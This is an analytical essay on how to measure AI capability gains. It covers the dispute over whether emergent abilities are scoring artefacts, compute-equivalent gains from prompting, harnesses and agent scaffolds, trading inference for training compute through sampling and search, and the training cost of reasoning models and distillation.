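Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, trace many of the reported jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, its expected accuracy is p¹⁰.

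| Reliability per step | Problems solved | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

On ten-step problems, a model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability per step goes from solving about one problem in ten to solving most of them, while its average number of mistakes per problem falls only from 2 to 0.5. Small test sets exaggerate the jump further. A model with 60% reliability per step will more often than not score exactly zero on a test of 100 such problems.

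In Schaeffer's version, the steps are tokens and p is e^(−loss), so a smooth fall in loss can produce a sharp rise in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the formula roughly matched their results for four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy jumped with model size, while the number of token changes needed to correct the answer fell smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smallest model was above chance.

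Schaeffer's team then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Jason Wei had listed as emergent appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. The team rescored LaMDA on some of these tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the team counted only images whose error was below a cutoff.

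Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving among models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps in accuracy, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the usual multiple-choice score has a threshold too.

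### Replies to the mirage argument

Some later studies found abrupt changes that persist under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models partway through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. This change is more gradual than an instant jump, but it still makes extrapolation from weaker models unreliable.

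*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random starting conditions. It tested whether the models could add longer numbers than those in training, and the results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. An average over many runs could therefore rise smoothly while each model either mostly had the ability or mostly lacked it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, though only in small models.

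A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks show discontinuities even under continuous scores. It also criticises the formula Schaeffer's team used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total rise in score by the typical score difference between models of neighbouring sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the typical difference is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

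Such findings are compatible with the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues, which was only that some reported abilities appeared to be mirages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up under different scores, prompts and test subsets, and if researchers can find an internal mechanism that explains it. Many of the published jumps would probably fail the first check, but the later experiments make it unlikely that all would.

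### What the dispute means for prompting

Gains from prompting would be real even if every jump in performance with scale were an artefact of scoring. The mirage argument concerns different ways of scoring the same outputs, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt changes the outputs. PaLM solved 39 more problems in every hundred with the prompt than without it.

The choice of score can change the estimated compute-equivalent gain (CEG) when the estimate relies on extrapolation. In principle, the CEG should be the same whether the tester measures whole problems solved or reliability per step, because two models that match on one measure also match on the other. But suppose that reliability per step on a ten-step problem rises by 7.5 points with every tenfold increase in compute, from 72.5% at 10²² FLOP to 80% at 10²³ and 95% at 10²⁵. A technique that raises the 10²³ model from 80% to 95% then has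 a CEG of 100. The same technique raises the share of whole problems solved from 11% to 60%. A forecaster who has only the whole-problem scores of 4% at 10²² FLOP and 11% at 10²³, and extends a straight line from them to 60%, would estimate a CEG of about 20 million.

This may partly explain why the log-linear formula gave a CEG of 26,000 for PaLM on GSM8K, where a model gets credit only for the final answer to a multi-step problem. The example assumes that the technique works by making each step more reliable. That is hard to check for chain-of-thought prompting because a model that answers directly writes no steps to grade.

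### Tasks closed to the bare model

Davidson and colleagues don't give a CEG for many scaffolds because a language model can't perform the tasks at all without them. One example is a 2023 system that used several instances of GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It could search the web, read documentation for laboratory equipment, write code and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. When asked to synthesise ibuprofen, it could look up the relevant chemistry and develop a procedure. GPT-4 on its own only returns text, and more pre-training would not connect it to a robot.

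Scoring the bare model at 0% and treating that as a flat baseline would confuse a lack of access with a lack of ability, since a model might know the entire procedure and still score zero. The undefined CEG also doesn't show how good the scaffold is, because it is undefined for both a short script that passes the model's commands to the robot and an elaborate planning system.

The CEG becomes usable again on tasks that a bare model can attempt, such as the programming test HumanEval. An agent program called LATS has the model write code, test it, reflect on failures and explore several alternatives as branches of a tree. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 10, using common estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. They also estimate that LATS multiplied inference compute by about 80.

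For tasks that only agents can attempt, they suggest comparing one agent program with another. Their data allow only a rough version of this. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, a simpler agent, while GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 when both answered directly. The log-linear formula gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But that slope comes from models that were not running inside an agent. A proper comparison would measure how much ReAct improves when it runs on models with more training compute.

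### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. A model can play only through a harness that shows it the game and passes on its moves, so there is no bare-model score as a baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, compares the same model in two harnesses.

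| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and manages long conversations by summarising older material, which is called compaction. The best score is 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, but these come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the adapter adds at least 36 points.

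The adapter did not achieve this by using more inference compute. Its runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard harness, the model may have spent many of its extra tokens reworking conclusions it had already reached.

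OpenAI had described this problem two months earlier for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

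Preserved reasoning may not account for all of Astra's improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at max effort in the Standard harness. That setting should leave little reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the conversation history probably matters a lot. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of the two features.

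ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded similarly to OpenAI's July results. OpenAI replies that benchmarks always test a model together with its settings, and that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. If so, the Standard harness removes something the models learned to rely on. Depending on which setup is the baseline, the 36-point difference is either a gain from the adapter or the removal of a handicap imposed by the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

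Comparisons between models are misleading if they mix the two harnesses. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, but that result came from the adapter.

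Even the like-for-like scores appear to jump from near zero, but part of that jump may come from newer models coping better with a restrictive harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. However, Sol's improvement on the public games shows that a model can be much more capable than its official score suggests.

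The adapter's gain can't be converted into training compute from these results. That would require a family of models that differ only in training compute, all tested in the Standard harness, and a curve that continues to 98.6%. Tools would complicate the comparison further. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter.

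### Three ways to classify these gains

Some people would convert all such gains into compute. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are efficiency gains because they let a much smaller model match a larger base model without them. This puts every improvement in the same unit, and if the comparison measures the compute saved in matching the base model, the result can stay finite even when the base model's performance levels off. The strongest objection is that such a saving can only be measured on tasks the base model could already do. The same commenter writes that training on problems with checkable answers made advanced mathematics and agentic tool use possible, which had been "far out of reach" for older frontier models. If that is right, there may be no larger base model to compare against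 on those tasks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes progress to three sources in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: training compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he calls "unhobbling". The first two each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Unhobbling covers chain of thought, tools, scaffolds and training on human feedback, which he thinks release abilities that a model already has but can't use by default. The ARC-AGI-3 result fits this description well, since the weights were the same in both harnesses.

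However, Aschenbrenner also wants to count progress from all three sources in orders of magnitude of effective compute. For unhobbling, this requires the same conversion that fails when the baseline is flat or missing, and without it, it is unclear how to add unhobbling to the other two. Adding them could also count some gains twice, because an efficiency estimate based on the benchmark scores of finished models already includes some of the gains from unhobbling. It is also often hard to tell whether a technique released an existing ability or added a new one, since a browser gives a model information it never learned and reinforcement learning changes its weights.

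Byrnes does not count such changes as efficiency gains. His list of changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'" includes long reasoning, training on human feedback, the ability to handle images, and tools. He thinks they have no direct connection to claims that efficiency improves by some factor every year. Excluding them avoids inventing a number where no baseline exists, as when a text-only model is asked about a picture.

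The best objection to Byrnes's view is that researchers have already quantified several items on the list. In the tests that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on TruthfulQA and two summarisation benchmarks, so the CEG of training on human demonstrations and preferences was above 130 there. Byrnes replied to the commenter that he was only defining the scope of his efficiency category and did not mean to downplay the rest. He added that Epoch AI's estimate uses prediction loss and that Amodei's remarks on compute multipliers did not seem to refer to these methods. That is a fair reason to leave them out of those two estimates, but it does not show that they cannot be measured. The gain from InstructGPT's training can be measured on individual tests, although no single efficiency factor describes it because the model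 showed little or no improvement on many other benchmarks.

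## Repeated sampling and search: trading inference compute for training compute

A developer can run a model many times on the same question and choose among its answers. The weights and the training compute stay the same, but every attempt adds inference compute. With many attempts, a small model can sometimes match a single attempt by a much larger one. How much training compute this replaces depends mainly on how well the developer can tell right answers from wrong ones.

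### From one correct sample to a correct answer

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so repeated runs on one prompt give different answers, called samples. If each sample is right with probability p, then all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent sample, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 samples. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

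Coverage equals accuracy only if the user can identify a correct answer whenever the samples include one. A user who picks at random from those 100 answers, about two of which are right, will be right only 2% of the time. If the task is a formal proof, a proof checker can test every sample, so the 87% is a real success rate. On a maths question, the evaluator needs an answer key to calculate pass@k, and the user doesn't have one.

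The formula holds for a single problem and gives badly wrong results when applied to a benchmark average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested a small model, Gemma-2B, on competitive programming problems. It succeeded on 0.02% of single attempts. If every problem had that same chance, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of them, but the model solved 7.1%. It had some chance on a few problems and practically none on the rest. Brown's team therefore estimated coverage separately for each problem, by drawing N samples, counting the c correct ones and calculating the chance that a random k of the N include a correct one:

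pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

They then averaged over the problems.

"Large Language Monkeys" reports that, with models that are now old, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one sample) kept rising on most tasks as the number of samples grew to 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The software's own tests identify the working fixes, though not perfectly. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, but removing those problems barely changed the outcome.

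### Voting and verifiers

When there is no reliable test, the simplest way to choose an answer is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. It needs no second model, but it only works when answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the other 60% over many different mistakes, the vote is almost always right with enough samples. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular mistake comes up 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote almost always pick that mistake.

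In best-of-n selection, a verifier scores each of n samples, and the sample with the highest score is selected. This can find a correct answer that the model produces only rarely. But a larger n also gives more chances to find wrong answers that the verifier overrates, and the method stops helping when these become as easy to find as right ones. A common compromise between best-of-n and majority voting adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

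Brown and colleagues tried all three selection methods on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy, a gain of less than one point from a hundred times more inference compute. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the gap. When the team read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers to the easier GSM8K problems, over 90% were sound, so a better verifier would have had correct reasoning to detect.

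AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, used partial checks to choose which programs to submit. It could generate up to a million programs for a problem but submit only ten. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then ran the rest on extra inputs written by another model, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives the share of problems solved with ten submissions when programs were filtered but not grouped.

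| Samples per problem | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 41 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% |

The smallest of these models with 10,000 samples slightly beat the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. Each of its samples took about an eighth as much compute, so its total inference compute was only a little higher. But the small model needs relatively more inference compute as the target rises. To match the 9-billion-parameter model at 10,000 samples, it would need roughly 250,000 samples, by interpolation, or about three times the inference compute. Even with a million samples, it did not match the larger model at 100,000.

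### Searching step by step

Voting and best-of-n choose among complete solutions, while tree search scores partial ones and uses further compute only on those that look promising. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of tree search on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2 and a verifier trained to rate each step of a solution.

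In beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the program samples 16 possible first steps, keeps the 4 with the best scores, samples 4 continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search also generates a few more steps before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate but uses more compute.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. This is probably because stronger search finds more solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Larger beam search budgets lowered accuracy on easy problems, but beam search helped consistently on fairly hard ones. No method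 made much progress on the hardest fifth.

Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to revise its earlier answers in sequence. This slightly outperformed independent sampling, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions. Picking the best method for each level of difficulty matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the samples. That saving leaves out the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

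Working in sequence also takes longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed fewer tokens when it wrote longer chains of reasoning than when it voted over many samples. But voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the samples ran in parallel.

Recent theory suggests that the choice of search algorithm can greatly affect how much sampling a problem requires. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, consider a problem with n steps, where each attempt at a step succeeds half the time and a wrong step leads to a dead end. For n = 10, a complete independent attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, while a program that detects and retries each wrong step needs about 20 steps in total. They prove that the best possible algorithm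 needs to store only the best partial solution so far, not a large tree. It samples next steps from that solution and moves on when one is an improvement.

The proof assumes the algorithm has correct estimates of how much work remains from every partial solution. Azarmehr and colleagues show that it can tolerate random errors in these estimates, but small errors in the worst possible places can make any efficient search fail. Snell's verifier had a related weakness, since search steered towards its errors. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a practical version of the algorithm solved 81% of problems, while an older tree search solved 74% and used more tokens. The practical version used about 20% fewer, though its 81% is the better of two runs. Better search can therefore reduce the inference compute needed to reach a given score without changing the model, and a metric based on training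 compute does not capture this algorithmic progress.

### Curves of equal performance

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, the combinations that reach the same score form a roughly L-shaped curve. It slopes down to the right because a model with more training needs fewer attempts. It becomes vertical at the left end, since below some amount of training no number of samples is enough, and flattens at the right end because even a very well-trained model has to run once. The CEG of a sampling method measures only the horizontal distance on this curve between the model that uses many samples and a model that answers once.

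Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated these curves from published results and their own runs of programs that play the board game Hex. The table lists the largest tradeoffs they found, converted from powers of ten.

| Method | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling programs, unlimited submissions | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
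| Sampling programs, ten submissions | 10-fold | about 28-fold |
| Tree search in Hex | about 40-fold | about 40-fold |

With the same AlphaCode samples, the possible saving in training compute falls from a factor of 1,000 to 10 when the system has to choose what to submit. The figure of 1,000 is the least certain because it relies on extrapolating to about twice the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, coverage levelled off, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that the same would eventually happen with code. In Hex, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 40 times more search for weak players, but near perfect play, more search could no longer make up for less training.

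Later estimates are similar, but not all are independent. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference compute is equivalent to about 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, citing Villalobos and Atkinson and an earlier study of Hex. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* adds that the trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

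*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the ten best-scoring models at each level of training and inference compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, each token from the smaller models takes about a third as much compute, so total inference compute rises less than 5-fold.

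That would make inference a much better substitute for training than the older estimates suggest. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because the models come from different developers and dates, and those with more training compute may also have better algorithms. Ruiloba Portilla makes a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took 9 times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. In every half-year of releases he examined, he also found that scores eventually levelled off as token use rose.

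### One budget for training and inference

How much inference compute a developer can buy by training a smaller model depends on how much the model will be used. Snell's team derived this from the usual 6ND FLOP for training a model with N parameters on D tokens, and 2NT for generating T tokens over its lifetime. Making the model M times larger and training it on the same text multiplies both amounts by M. A developer who keeps the small model and spends the same total can multiply its inference compute by

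M + 3(M − 1)·D/T

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compares PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. When both models get the same total compute for training and inference, the smaller one can use about 258 times its normal inference per question if its normal lifetime output is 0.16 times its training text. That multiple falls to 63 if the output is 0.79 times the training text, and to 16 if it is 22 times.

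On easy and medium problems, extra inference generally improved results more than a larger model did when usage was low. On the hardest problems, or with heavy usage, the larger model usually did better. Several experimental choices favoured the small model. Its search method was chosen for each difficulty level using the answer key, while the larger model answered once, without search. The larger model was also scaled up without more training data, which is not the best use of extra training compute. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can beat a particular larger model within a fixed total compute budget, but not that it would beat the best model that could be trained with the same compute.

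### A plateau for models without reasoning training

More recent work suggests that sampling cannot always make up for training. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that models without reasoning training reach a plateau, and that no amount of inference compute can lift them to the level of reasoning models. They tested five such models, including Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and several reasoning models, mostly smaller ones trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which they could not use voting.

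The most direct comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B and a version of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Given up to 256 samples per question, the original model did not match the distilled one, and it was competitive only at very small inference budgets. Cutting the distilled model's reasoning chains short lowered its performance to about the original's level. Majority voting was usually the best selection method, and elaborate revision schemes added little for reasoning models.

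The results support a plateau for the methods tested, but the phrase "no matter how much" goes beyond them. The experiments stopped at 256 samples, and where a method needed a judge, the same model scored its own answers. Wang and colleagues used no trained verifiers and acknowledge that these might narrow the gap. Voting is expected to plateau because extra samples only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. Brown's results suggest that an ordinary model can often produce the right answer among thousands of samples while every practical selection method misses it. The limit may therefore lie in selecting answers at least as much as in generating them.

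The plateau also complicates the graph. The two 70-billion-parameter models probably differ little in total training compute, because fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of it. Yet one reaches scores that the other did not reach with any number of votes. A curve of equal performance therefore applies only to one training method and one method of choosing answers, and changing either moves the whole curve.

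### When the saving is used up

Suppose a developer can get the same score from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that answers once or one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that takes 100 samples. The larger model has about 264 billion parameters and the smaller about 83 billion, using the rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is twice the square root of training compute. Each sample is 1,000 tokens long, and generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

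- One answer from the large model takes 2 × 264 billion × 1,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- One answer from the small model takes 100 × 2 × 83 billion × 1,000 ≈ 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The small model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses about 1.61 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more per answer, so the break-even point is about 560 million answers. The small model uses about 32 times as much inference compute per answer as the large one. This is close to the 28-fold increase that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for a tenfold saving in training compute with limited submissions, so the assumption of equal scores is plausible for such tasks.

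| Answers over the model's lifetime | Total compute, large model (FLOP) | Total compute, small model (FLOP) | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 |
| 100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 |
| 560 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 10 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.09 |
| 110 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.04 |

The last row shows a year of service to 300 million people who each ask one question a day, a scenario that Villalobos and Atkinson use. At that rate, the extra inference compute exceeds the training compute saved in less than two days. A laboratory that needs a million answers for its own research keeps nearly all of the saving. Answers ten times longer would lower the break-even point to 56 million answers. A verifier can roughly double the inference compute, which would lower the break-even point to about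 270 million. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, for example, rating 100 candidates raised inference compute to 200 times its original level.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that developers can't spread inference costs over many uses, as they can with training costs, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. If both models needed a tenth of the compute per answer, the break-even point would rise tenfold, to 5.6 billion answers. The service with 300 million users would pass it in under three weeks.

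The small model's sampling would have a CEG of 10 in every row of the table, although its effect on total compute ranges from an almost tenfold saving to a more than 25-fold increase. No single training-compute multiplier can describe a method whose compute requirements grow with use. An estimate of its efficiency also has to state the number of samples, how the system chooses among them, and how many answers the model will give.

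## Reasoning models: inference gains trained into the weights

Repeated sampling requires a way to identify the right answer every time the model is used, while reinforcement learning (RL) requires one only during training. The developer has a model attempt problems with known answers, then adjusts the weights to make chains of thought that end in the right answer more likely. The trained model writes such chains without being prompted to, and its first attempt succeeds much more often.

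### How a right answer changes the weights

In the most common method, called RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer but not the reasoning. The program compares a maths answer with the answer key, or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

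advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right responses more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. It repeats this for many problems, each time with new responses from the updated model.

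RL trains a model on its own successful chains of thought, which makes step-by-step text more likely in every conversation, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt of 2022 did so only in the conversation where it was used. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a trillion-parameter base model that rarely wrote out derivations and trained it with RL, without giving it human-written solutions to copy. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest.

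RL is part of training, so its compute counts as training compute, including the part used to generate responses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 responses per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per response, so the run used at most 27 billion tokens, counting both right and wrong responses. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the run took at most roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of it for generation.

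Early reasoning models used little compute for RL compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. A tenfold increase over R1-Zero would bring RL to 37.5% of pre-training compute, and a hundredfold increase would bring it to nearly four times pre-training compute. A metric that counts only pre-training could therefore omit most of the training compute in later reasoning models, although it omitted little in the first ones.

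Loss on a fixed text still misses the main benefit of RL, because the model writes no chain of thought during a loss test.

### Copying another model's reasoning

Distillation can teach a smaller model to reason by imitation. A reasoning model (the teacher) writes out solutions, the developer usually keeps only the correct ones, and the smaller model (the student) learns to predict them token by token. This training resembles pre-training, except that the teacher's RL has shaped the text.

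Distillation can work better than running RL on the student itself. Tang and colleagues distilled reasoning from a model that had completed its first stage of RL into a 104-billion-parameter base model, which matched or exceeded the results of prolonged RL on that same base model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 100,000 of their own model's solutions scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 800,000 samples.

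Training the student takes little compute. For comparison with RL, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model for one and a half epochs on 40,000 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. If every solution had been 16,384 tokens long, this would have taken about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one thirty-sixth of the upper limit for the RL run. Generating those solutions would have taken another 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, plus the compute for any rejected ones. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

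Including the teacher's training compute can reverse the result. Suppose a student trained with 10²³ FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 10²⁴, and the teacher took 10²⁵. The CEG is 10 if only the student's training is counted. If the teacher was trained only for this student, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times what the ordinary model took. If a hundred students share the teacher, each one's share is 10²³ FLOP and the gain is 5. A developer who already has a teacher can reasonably leave out its training compute, but a forecaster estimating how little compute the whole field needs for some ability has to include it.

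Distillation may also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng's team distilled the same maths solutions into Google's Gemma 3, it became worse across all the non-maths areas they tested. Their Qwen model lost less, perhaps because the teacher was another Qwen model. A CEG from a maths test would not reflect these losses.

### Converting o1's score into training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the CEG of early reasoning models for Epoch AI in 2025. OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on maths and science tests.

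Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate the compute at which a GPT model would match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

A simple sigmoid shows how this works. If s is the score as a fraction, C is pre-training compute and C₅₀ is the compute needed to score 50%, then

s/(1 − s) = (C/C₅₀)^b

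The left side is the odds of a right answer, and b sets the steepness. If ordinary models score 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁵, the odds rise from 1/3 to 1. They triple with every tenfold increase in compute, so b is about 0.48. If a reasoning model based on the 10²⁵ model scores 75%, its odds are 3, another tripling, so the curve gives 10²⁶ FLOP and the CEG is 10. The CEG rises steeply near the top of the curve, from 100 at a score of 90% to about 480 at 95%.

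On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the CEG of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two maths tests (the hardest level of MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME) and for other versions of o1 and o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The Claude results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

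According to Ho and Berg, reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. Counting the full 20% would reduce a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 9 only to 7.5, though this calculation omits the extra inference compute.

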